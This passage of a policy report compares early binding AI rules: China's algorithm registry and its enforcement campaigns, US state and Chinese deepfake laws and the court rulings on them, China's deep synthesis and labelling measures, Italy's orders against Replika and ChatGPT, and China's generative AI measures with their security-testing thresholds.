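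After chatbots arrived, the registry began to work like a licence for them. According to Sheehan, regulators in 2023 would not accept generative AI filings until they were satisfied that the models were safe, although the filing rules had not changed. Zhang, however, reported lawyers' observations that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Bit Wise, the pseudonymous author of the 2024 article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process, and attributed most of the confusion to treating two procedures as one. In this account, the original algorithm filing still exists and is largely a formality. For generative AI services open to the public, the CAC added a second filing that is close to a licence, because the model is tested before release and no company can launch until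 it passes. The lawyers contradicted one another on some details, such as whether provincial offices run the tests themselves, but they agreed on this basic difference between the two filings.

Press reports tend to blur filing and approval. For instance, Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms from the likes of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent* described a batch of deep synthesis filings as approvals. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists further batches up to January 2026.

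The latest official count covers generative AI but not ordinary recommendation algorithms, so it does not give the size of the whole registry. The CAC (国家网信办) reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026, up from 190 in August 2024. Another 955 applications, which use an already filed model, had gone through a lighter registration with local offices. On 9 November 2026 the CAC closed the algorithm filing system that Article 24 names, along with the blockchain one. A joint system for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain replaced them, according to 国家网信办's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The duty to file continues on the new site.

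### Whether New York was a model

Sheehan reports that during the CAC's consultations on the recommendation rules, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms. The directory resulted from a mayoral executive order requiring city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used in making decisions. It gives each algorithm's purpose, how it works in basic terms and, in some cases, the kinds of data behind it. One entry describes a model for assessing teachers, which compares pupils' results with predictions based on their earlier scores, disabilities and economic disadvantage.

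There is no other direct evidence, and Sheehan claims only that New York may have inspired the registry. The CAC can consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, so one suggestion is weak evidence of what its drafters did. There are also good domestic explanations for the registry. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry, nobody could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. The CAC also already had its blockchain register.

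The best evidence for New York's influence is that China's algorithm registry, unlike earlier Chinese registers, publishes descriptions of what companies have filed, in a form much like the New York entries. But resemblance alone is weak evidence. The CNIL's public list under the French law of 1978 covered private companies, as China's registry does and New York's does not, yet nobody in Sheehan's account mentions the French list. The evidence that *Renwu* prompted the protection of workers is much better, because people who advised on the drafting named the article as the cause.

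### Enforcement from 2024 to 2026

Chinese regulators have mostly enforced the provisions through campaigns, in which they tell platforms to inspect themselves and correct what they find. *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026), an editorial by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes a campaign on recommendation algorithms that the CAC and three other departments ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Several leading platforms then gave more weight to positive-energy content, improved users' choices, varied their recommendations and disclosed more about how their algorithms worked.

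In January 2026 the authorities introduced a trial "negative list" of forbidden algorithmic practices for delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping, travel and ticketing platforms. New rules that month also barred trading platforms from using big data to charge discriminatory prices (Cheng, 2026, *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds*). Representatives of 19 large platforms then had to attend a CAC meeting about the list, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026).

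The CAC reported the results on 8 May. Meituan, Didi, JD.com and others had made 63 changes, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). Several platforms promised not to allocate orders by a rider's age, gender or record of accepting work, and platforms had largely stopped fining riders for lateness. The CAC also admitted that some companies were correcting only selected problems or waiting for their competitors to act first. This admission is probably more reliable than the figures, which are the regulator's account of its own campaign.

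A separate drive on behalf of gig workers grew from 8 major platforms in 2025 to 25 in 2026, plus local ones (沈, 2026, *中央社会工作部：开展平台算法综合治理，维护新就业群体合法权益*, *Science and Technology Daily*). In some cities, the delivery clock now stops while a rider waits at a red light. By 10 November, 18 companies had signed agreements on working rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers (中国青年网 [China Youth Net], 2026, *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万*). Under these agreements, Meituan dropped its lateness fines, and the courier firm SF promised 30 days' notice of major changes to pay. Many of these companies now have a person review who was at fault for a problem instead of letting software decide.

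The large penalties have come under other rules. In July 2026 the market regulator fined the travel company Ctrip 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its dominant market position, more than 50,000 times the maximum under Article 31. Neither Xinhua nor the 第一财经 editorial mentions any fine under the provisions themselves. The campaign of late 2024 is a reasonable date for the start of systematic enforcement, but no date can be given for a first penalty. In *促进网络平台健康规范发展*, an article published on 1 December in the party journal *Qiushi*, 杨 (2026) counts the provisions among the rules that govern platforms and acknowledges that opaque algorithms and price discrimination still occur.

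### Censorship, and a state outside the rules

One objection critics make to treating these rules as AI regulation is that they are a form of censorship. The text largely supports this. The content duties came first, and the option to turn recommendations off and the protections for workers came later. The 2024 campaign's results included more prominence for "positive-energy" content, and the same 杨 article says platforms should give such content more traffic. Sheehan and Du write that, under the registry, companies assess their own security risks and send the assessment to the government, which decides what counts as a risk, while the public has no part in judging whether an algorithm is biased.

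European ranking rules let a platform promote what it likes as long as it explains its rankings, so a Chinese rule on the same technology differs in kind. That difference doesn't mean the Chinese rule isn't binding or that it only censors, since Articles 20 and 21 have no obvious use for censorship.

The other objection is that the rules are meaningless because Xi Jinping and the party can ignore them. Sheehan replied in 2023 that companies still have to build their products to meet the requirements, and that the products then carry those features abroad. Meituan and other companies have since made changes, often reluctantly, which supports his point that the rules affect companies, even if they don't bind the government.

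The provisions cover internet information services, so a court or police system that scores people would normally fall outside them. By contrast, the French law of 1978 applied to judges and government offices, and New York's directory lists only public agencies' algorithms. Chinese officials have some duties, such as processing a filing within 30 working days and keeping companies' submissions confidential, but the penalties in Articles 31 to 33 apply only to providers. The provisions also do not limit how the state treats couriers who organise. In the years before the *Renwu* article, police often detained the leaders of couriers' strikes. An Ele.me driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages in January 2021, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser. The CAC published its draft protections for couriers that August.

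## Rules on deepfakes and synthetic media, 2019 to 2025

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording generated or altered with AI to realistically show something that never happened. By the end of 2019, three US states and China had adopted binding rules that covered deepfakes. The states acted a few months earlier, but their laws target the person who makes or spreads a fake, while the Chinese rules also target the service that carries it.

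### Four laws and a notice

Virginia had the first law in force. Since 2014 it had been a crime there to spread or sell nude images of someone without permission, maliciously and with the intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. An amendment, the Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019), extended this to recognisable people whose images had been used "in creating, adapting, or modifying" a picture. It took effect on 1 July 2019, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Virginia Takes First Step to Address “Deep Fake” Images and Video* (2019). The amendment's wording closely matches a federal definition from 1996, which Congress wrote to ban altered sexual images of identifiable children. The Virginia law names no technology and covers images "created by any means whatsoever".

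Texas followed on 1 September with an election law, *S.B. No. 751* (Texas Legislature, 2019). It made it an offence to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Because the statute joins creation and publication with "and", someone who passes on a video that another person made does not seem to commit the offence, although *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes*, by the lawyers Mirell and Geller (2019), treats the two acts as separate offences. The definition does not cover fake photographs or sound recordings.

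California's two laws applied from 1 January 2020. AB 602 lets people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves. They can claim $1,500 to $30,000 without proving a financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A disclaimer on the video is not a defence. AB 730 bans materially deceptive images and recordings of a candidate within 60 days of an election unless they carry a disclosure, and exempts satire and genuine news. Its author, the state legislator Marc Berman, cited a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, that someone had slowed down without using AI so that she appeared to slur her words.

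Two scandals in 2019 drew Chinese regulators' attention to deepfakes. In February a user called "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. In April a subcommittee of the national legislature proposed a ban on infringing people's rights to their likeness through "information technology fabrication". Sheehan dates its adoption to June, but it became law only with the Civil Code, which the legislature passed in May 2020 and which took effect in January 2021. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and users worried about how it would use their faces.

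The CAC and two other agencies then issued the Provisions on the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services. According to Mok (2020, *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services*), they were dated 18 November 2019 and took effect on 1 January 2020, the same day as California's laws. Audio and video services received them before the public saw them on 29 November, according to Reuters (*Starting in 2020, China will require videos created using AI or VR*).

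| Rule | Adopted | Applied | Who must comply | Does a label make the fake lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, intimate images | March 2019 | 1 July 2019 | anyone who maliciously spreads or sells them | no |
| Texas, election videos | May 2019 (final vote) | 1 September 2019 | anyone who makes one and has it published | disputed |
| California AB 602, intimate images | October 2019 | 1 January 2020 | anyone who makes or discloses them | no |
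| California AB 730, election media | October 2019 | 1 January 2020 | anyone who distributes them | yes |
| China, audio and video | November 2019 | 1 January 2020 | online services and their users | yes, unless the content is otherwise banned |

Sources disagree on whether a disclaimer protects a deepfake in Texas, where the law applies only to videos made "with the intent to deceive". Mirell and Geller suggest that a disclaimer could rebut the claim of intent. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) lists Texas among three states that prohibit certain election deepfakes even when they carry an AI warning.

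The difference in who must comply matters more than the few months between the dates. Virginia expressly exempts internet services from responsibility for what their users post. American victims had to find and sue the person responsible or persuade a prosecutor to act. Article 11 of the Chinese provisions requires both the service and the user to conspicuously mark "non-genuine" audio or video made with deep learning or similar technology, and bars both from using it for fake news. Article 12 requires services to run detection tools and to immediately stop transmitting any unmarked fake they find until they have marked it.

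The Chinese text was weaker in legal form because the agencies issued it as a notice to local offices rather than a ministerial order, which probably places it below a departmental rule. A document of that rank cannot create its own penalties, and Article 18 refers violations to existing laws. Reuters reported that breaking the rules could be a crime, but this is true only where the conduct is already a crime under another law. Sheehan says the provisions were probably a "slapdash" response to Zao and criticises the labelling duty as vague.

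In June 2019, five months before China adopted compulsory marking of deepfakes, Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a bill in Congress to punish people who spread deepfakes without a digital watermark. The bill had not received a committee hearing when Mirell and Geller wrote in October 2019.

### The American laws in court

Lawyers disagreed immediately over whether the state laws violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at Berkeley, argued that California's were constitutional because the deepfakes they covered offer "nothing useful to public discourse". A TribTalk opinion article, *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* (2019), predicted that the Texas law would probably fail in court. It relied mainly on a 2012 ruling in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours,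 on the ground that the Constitution protects some deliberate lies.

The Texas deepfake offence, section 255.004(d) of the state's election code, survived despite that forecast. In *Ex parte Stafford* (2024), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals struck down subsection (b) of the same section, which made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message. Prosecutors had charged John Stafford, a Democratic activist, over text messages presented as coming from Republican candidates, according to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024). A lower court had objected that subsection (b) was not limited to false communications. Subsection (d) is harder to attack on that ground because it requires an intent to deceive. It was still in the code when the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 556* proposed extending it from videos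 to "artificially generated media".

California lost in court over two later laws, which Newsom signed on 17 September 2024. AB 2839 banned maliciously distributing deceptive election content for up to 120 days before a vote. AB 2655 went further than any of the 2019 laws by requiring large platforms to block or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire online, sued the same day. Two weeks later the federal judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*).

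In August 2025 Mendez ruled against both. He held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what users post, and barred the state from enforcing it against X and Rumble. The duty he struck down was to remove candidate deepfakes that users report, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Later that month, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he found that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. California appealed. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), the two free-speech groups asked the appeals court in March 2026 to uphold the ruling.

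The case did not concern California's 2019 laws, AB 730 and AB 602, so it did not invalidate them. The legislature passed AB 730 with an expiry date, which it later moved to 2027. Virginia's law was still in force in August 2026. A 2024 amendment extended the law, titled *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* in the Code of Virginia, to some obscene images that show no nudity.

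Courts can block even disclosure requirements. In September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI advertising law against a former legislator and a political committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The law requires a disclaimer on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, and the judge found it likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, 2026, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*). The decision protects only the plaintiffs and does not bind judges elsewhere. But 28 of the 31 states with election deepfake laws rely on disclosure, so the reasoning would threaten most of those laws if other courts accepted it.

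### More state laws, and an act of Congress

Most of those 31 states legislated in 2024 or later. Laws on sexual deepfakes spread further and faster. According to Ballotpedia, 32 states had one in January 2025, 45 by July, and 46 by January 2026, when 28 had a law on political deepfakes. The gap probably exists because courts protect political speech more strongly than sexual images published without consent.

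Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue that laws built around a definition of AI become outdated. Deceivers can evade a narrow definition by switching tools, while a broad one can cover ordinary photo editing. This criticism is fair for many newer laws but less so for those of 2019. Virginia's law applies regardless of the tool used, and Texas defined a deepfake video by what it appears to show. The test in California's election law is whether the manipulation would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression of what the candidate said or did.

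The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the offence does not cover matters of public concern.

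The Act's criminal provisions applied immediately, while websites and apps that host users' content had until 19 May 2026 to set up a complaints procedure. After a valid request from the person depicted, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, which defeated AB 2655 in court, but Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes. Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that 48 hours leaves little time to check a request and that platforms will delete lawful material to be safe.

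American platforms became subject to a national duty on deepfakes more than six years after Chinese platforms did. The American duty is also much narrower. Platforms do not have to look for fakes until somebody complains, they do not have to label anything, and the Act does not cover political deepfakes.

### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

Chinese writers first learned about deepfakes largely from the United States. Sheehan found that Chinese state media first covered them in August 2018, when *Science and Technology Daily* reported on a detection project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. During the Face Change Bro scandal, *Beijing Youth Daily* cited a video explainer by the Carnegie Endowment. Others cited research at New York University, or a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed had made with the director Jordan Peele. These reports are good evidence that American work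 shaped how the Chinese press understood the problem, but not that Chinese officials borrowed any American rule.

In early 2019 the CAC also asked an alliance of companies, universities and state bodies to study AI and online content. From January 2020 the alliance's committee collected companies' recommendations and their descriptions of software for making or detecting deepfakes.

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and film and games businesses, had reason to fear a broad crackdown on synthetic media. In May 2020 its research institute published a report proposing the term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfake", which it called an "amateur and unscientific" name for all AI-generated content that stigmatised the technology. The institute acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference and reviewed American and European bills, but urged governments not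 to rush. According to Sheehan, Chinese state media had never used "deep synthesis" before the report.

The party's outline of December 2020 still called for rules on deepfakes. The CAC's draft of 28 January 2022, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), used the term "deep synthesis" instead. The word "deepfake" appears only in an article accompanying the finished rules. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied for the change or whether officials adopted a term already in use. He also suggests that Tencent's report may have partly backfired. Tencent described many kinds of generated media to show how useful the technology was, and the regulators then wrote a definition that covered them. They may have planned a broad rule anyway, so the evidence for Tencent's influence is much stronger for the name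 than for the scope.

### What the deep synthesis provisions require

The official Chinese text shows that a CAC meeting approved the provisions on 3 November 2022. The CAC, the industry ministry and the public security ministry signed them on 25 November, and they applied from 10 January 2023. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022), gives 3 November as the date the CAC issued them, although it also lists 25 November. The provisions are a departmental rule, so they probably rank above the 2019 notice.

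Article 23 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in AGORA's translation, defines deep synthesis as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar technologies to generate text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It lists question-and-answer dialogues, voice conversion, music, face swaps, image restoration and digital characters. The ministries signed this definition five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody drafted it with such capable chatbots in mind.

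Article 16 of the provisions requires a service to attach a technical mark to everything its users generate or edit with it, in a way that does not interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the output might confuse or mislead the public. Its examples include chatbots that imitate people, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes. For other output, the service must offer users a labelling function and tell them about it. Nobody may remove or hide either kind of mark.

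Article 14 requires services that let users edit faces or voices to prompt those users to notify the person concerned and get their separate consent, but the services do not have to check that users did so. A person whose face is used in a fake can still rely on the Civil Code. Platforms must also keep logs and verify users' identities, which should help identify whoever made the fake.

The provisions also cover companies that the public never deals with, called "technical supporters", such as a firm whose face-generation model runs inside another company's app. According to the translation in the legal database CYRILLA, Article 19 requires these suppliers to file their algorithms in the registry, as the services that use them must. Article 15 requires both to assess the security of tools that generate faces and voices, or that produce content touching on national security or "the nation's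 image". App stores must check that services have done this before offering them. No US law of 2019 put duties on a company that only supplied a tool.

Article 22 sets no fines and refers to other laws for penalties, but regulators can order a service to suspend updates or new registrations if they find serious security risks. Several duties also serve censorship, as some do in the recommendation rules. A service must review what users type and what the system produces, and must record and report "negative" as well as illegal information. The ban on fake news has no exception for labelled material.

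Zhang's claim that China was the first country to curb deepfakes, in early 2023, is therefore hard to defend. China had already required labels on them for three years. The deep synthesis provisions are more plausibly the first detailed national rules to cover synthetic media as a whole, from the model supplier to the app store. Virginia was the first to restrict any kind of deepfake by law, unless the federal law of 1996 counts.

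### Two labels on one picture

The 2022 provisions did not specify what a label should look like or what should happen when a picture moves between services. Four agencies addressed both points in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, dated 7 March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which gives the technical details. The measures replace the distinction between marks and labels with explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's metadata.

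Suppose a user asks a Chinese image generator for a picture of a flooded street, 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high.

1. The generator puts an explicit label at an edge or corner, with wording such as "AI-generated". The characters must be at least 5 per cent as tall as the picture's shorter side, so here 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 pixels.
2. It writes an implicit label into the metadata. This records that the picture is AI-generated, the name or code of the company that generated it, and a reference number for the picture.
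3. The user posts the file on a social media platform, which must check the metadata. It finds the implicit label, adds a clear notice next to the post, and adds its own identity and reference number to the metadata.
4. Suppose the user takes a screenshot, which loses the metadata, and crops out the corner. If the user still declares that the picture is synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the user does not, but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the picture as suspected.

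If the platform's detector also misses the generated image of a flood, the image circulates as a real photograph. The rules prohibit maliciously removing a label or providing tools to do so, but the system depends on the platform noticing the removal. A generation service may omit the visible label at a user's request if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the service keeps records for at least six months.

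Some of the demand for labels came from rumours. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* cites a March 2025 rumour that a male star, whom many people took to be the singer Jay Chou, had lost one to two billion yuan gambling in Macau. Chou's management responded on 11 March, four days after the date on the measures, so the episode illustrates the regulators' concern but probably did not prompt the rule. Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains comparable labelling duties that start later.

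Evidence on compliance is mostly indirect. The largest platforms, including WeChat, Weibo and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), introduced labelling functions around the start date, but that does not show how many people use them. The regulator evidently considered voluntary declarations insufficient. In May 2026, China Daily reported that platforms must require users to choose a labelling option before publishing a short video. The options include "AI-generated content", "fictional or dramatized content" and, for videos of real events, "no label required". This should help with people who forget or don't bother to label their videos, but someone who wants to pass off a fake as real can still choose the last option.

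## The first binding measures on chatbots: Italy and China in 2023

When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022, binding rules already applied to such services. The GDPR covered any chatbot offered to people in the EU. In China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, the recommendation provisions had listed content-generating software since March 2022, and the deep synthesis provisions would cover question-and-answer services from 10 January 2023. It was unclear what any of these rules required of such a capable chatbot.

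Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator to act against a chatbot company after ChatGPT's launch, and it began with a smaller product. South Korea's privacy commission had already fined the start-up Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $90,000) in April 2021 for training its chatbot, Lee Luda, on people's private messages.

### Replika

Replika, an app from the American company Luka, gives each user a "virtual friend" that can also act as a romantic partner or mentor. In early 2023 journalists reported that it gave minors unsuitable replies, and users complained in app store reviews about sexual content. The Garante found that the sign-up process asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. The app let users continue the conversation even when they said they were under age.

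The Garante's president signed an emergency order on 2 February 2023. The *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) required Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy as soon as it received the order, and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. This amounted to a ban, because a chatbot can't answer without processing what people type. Ignoring the order was a crime in Italy as well as grounds for a GDPR fine.

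The reasoning rested entirely on data protection law. Luka's privacy policy did not explain how the company used children's data, which breached the GDPR's duty to inform people. This also left unclear which legal basis Luka relied on. The GDPR requires one, such as consent or a contract, for every use of personal data. Luka could not rely on a contract with minors, because Italian law does not let them conclude one for a service like this.

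Luka blocked access from Italy. In June 2023 the Garante offered to suspend the order on six conditions, including an age gate and a "cooling-off period" to stop a child who had failed the gate from immediately entering an earlier birth year. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, reported that the breaches alleged in February 2023 had occurred. Luka has challenged the fine in court.

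### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the Italian news agency AGI (2023). Ten days later the Garante's president used the same emergency power against OpenAI. Two machine translations of the order on Diffchecker, one of them by OpenAI's own GPT-4, give four grounds:

- OpenAI told neither its users nor the people whose data it had collected what it did with that data.
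- It had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, which made the data inaccurate.
- Nobody checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over.

According to IRIS Merlin, the European Audiovisual Observatory's newsletter, the order limited the processing of personal data, and OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate. The order did not mention closing ChatGPT. OpenAI and the regulator met by video on 5 April.

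On 11 April the Garante replaced the open-ended block with nine demands, seven of them due by 30 April (*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). OpenAI had to publish a notice for users and non-users on how it trained its models, and give people in Italy a way to object to the use of their data. It had to add an age gate and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations. It could rely instead on consent or on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the harm to the person. It had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and present a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

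One of the seven required OpenAI to let people correct false statements ChatGPT made about them. The Garante accepted that correction might be technically impossible, in which case people could have their data erased.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had added an information page for users and for people whose data it had taken from public sources, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). It also gave users across Europe a form to keep their chats out of training (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). The Garante welcomed the changes and asked for the age verification and the campaign, which were still outstanding.

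Probably no later measure against a chatbot has changed a product so widely so quickly. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) harshly criticizes the fines but agrees that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to.

### The fine and its fate in Rome

On 2 November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month media campaign, for failures that included the missing legal basis, the poor privacy notice and the unreported data breach. OpenAI sued, and a judge in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full amount, then annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

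The Tribunale di Roma (2026) decided the case on competence, meaning which regulator may act, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. A company with no office in the EU can face every national authority at once. Once it has a main establishment in one member state, that state's regulator leads on cross-border cases under the "one-stop shop". OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian block. The Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its case for a fine and more than eight months before the Garante decided it.

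The Garante argued that any breach that ended before February 2024 stayed with Italy, and that it had sent only the continuing one to Ireland. The judge disagreed. A 2019 EDPB opinion says that pending cases move to the lead authority when a company sets up in the EU. The opinion says the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, and the judge read that word as allowing for finished ones too. She added that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to judge the merits to classify the breach before it knew whether the regulator had the power to act.

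Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations now. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) says the case has simply moved to the Irish regulator, which will presumably deal with it. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that there may be nobody who can punish the conduct, because the Irish regulator's jurisdiction comes from OpenAI's Irish office and the conduct took place before that office existed. It gives the hypothetical example of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company under investigation by a dozen European authorities, opening an EU office a month before one of them issues a fine.

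I think that objection fits the GDPR's logic better, though only an Irish decision or a ruling from the EU's top court would settle it. Replika's case may raise the same point, since Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands.

The judgment did not affect the 2023 emergency orders, and the GDPR still lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures. But Italy lost the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also looked into ChatGPT, but by March 2026 none had published a decision on that period.

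### China's draft and what became of it

The Garante set out its nine binding demands on 11 April 2023. On the same day, the CAC published draft measures on generative AI and, as the consultancy PwC China noted, the US Commerce Department asked for public comments on AI accountability, but neither of these documents was binding.

Comments on the Chinese draft closed on 10 May, and a CAC meeting passed the measures on 23 May. The CAC then needed the consent of six other agencies, and all seven signed on 10 July, according to the order that accompanies the text. They published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 13 July and set 15 August as the start date. The whole process took four months. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), the DigiChina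 project's translation of the draft, can be compared with the final Chinese text.

| Point | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | development and use of generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | services to the public only; research and in-house use exempt |
| Truth | content must be true and accurate | providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
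| Penalty where no higher law sets one | warning and order to correct; then suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | warning and order to correct; then suspension |

The change in scope mattered most to companies. Under the draft, a laboratory could have had duties while still developing a model. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, wrote that the exemption greatly lightened the burden on developers at the research stage and reassured businesses that wanted a chatbot for their own staff. The exemption also means a Chinese company can train a very powerful model with no duties under these measures until it opens the model to the public.

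The draft's requirement that content be true was probably impossible to meet, because language models produce likely text and some of it is false whatever the developer does. The final wording instead requires effort suited to the type of service. Within three months of each other, an Italian regulator and a Chinese one had both adjusted a demand for accuracy to what the technology could do. The CAC did not relax the political content rules in the same way. Article 4 still requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity.

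Removing the fines was less generous than it looks, because the draft's fines were as low as those in the recommendation provisions, and the final measures kept both the power to suspend a service and the reference to higher laws. PwC China presented the removal as a sign that regulators preferred to guide companies first. The final measures also dropped the draft's requirements that providers retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content and that they check users' real identities.

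To explain why the CAC gave so much ground, Reuters, in *China publishes interim rules on generative AI*, pointed to a slow recovery after the pandemic and to Beijing's signals that its long crackdown on technology companies was over. 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study by a law professor at Kobe University, calls the July text an abrupt turn towards innovation. The six extra signatories included the planning commission and the science ministry, which have reasons to want a strong AI industry. They may have pushed for the changes, though it's not known which agency asked for which change.

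Article 20 of the final text lets the CAC have foreign chatbot services blocked by technical means if they break the rules. Another Han Kun analysis found that on 31 July 2023, before the measures applied, a leading app store operator (Apple, according to press reports) removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT in China. The operator cited the deep synthesis rules and a missing licence from the industry ministry in its explanation to developers.

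### How a chatbot gets approved

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this to practically every chatbot open to the public. A company tests its own model, then sends the CAC's provincial office a report on the results, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The provincial office checks the documents and passes them to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision. The first approvals came at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect, and Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August.

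Companies had little idea what counted as a pass until the national committee for cybersecurity standards published TC260-003, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), on 29 February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The largest groups are discrimination, with nine, and breaches of core socialist values, with eight. The other three cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

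The tests start with training data. A developer must reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable:

0.96 × 4,000 = 3,840, so 160 bad items are the most a model can have and still pass

Software also checks at least a tenth of the collection, with a pass mark of 98 per cent.

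Testing the model's answers takes three sets of questions.

1. The general set has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The company draws 1,000 of them, and at least 900 answers must be acceptable.
2. The second set has at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse. Of 300 drawn, it must refuse at least 285 (95 per cent).
3. The third set has at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. Of 300 drawn, it may refuse no more than 15 (5 per cent).

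A chatbot that changed the subject whenever politics came up would easily pass the second test but fail the third, so chatbots have to discuss politics and give the approved kind of answer.

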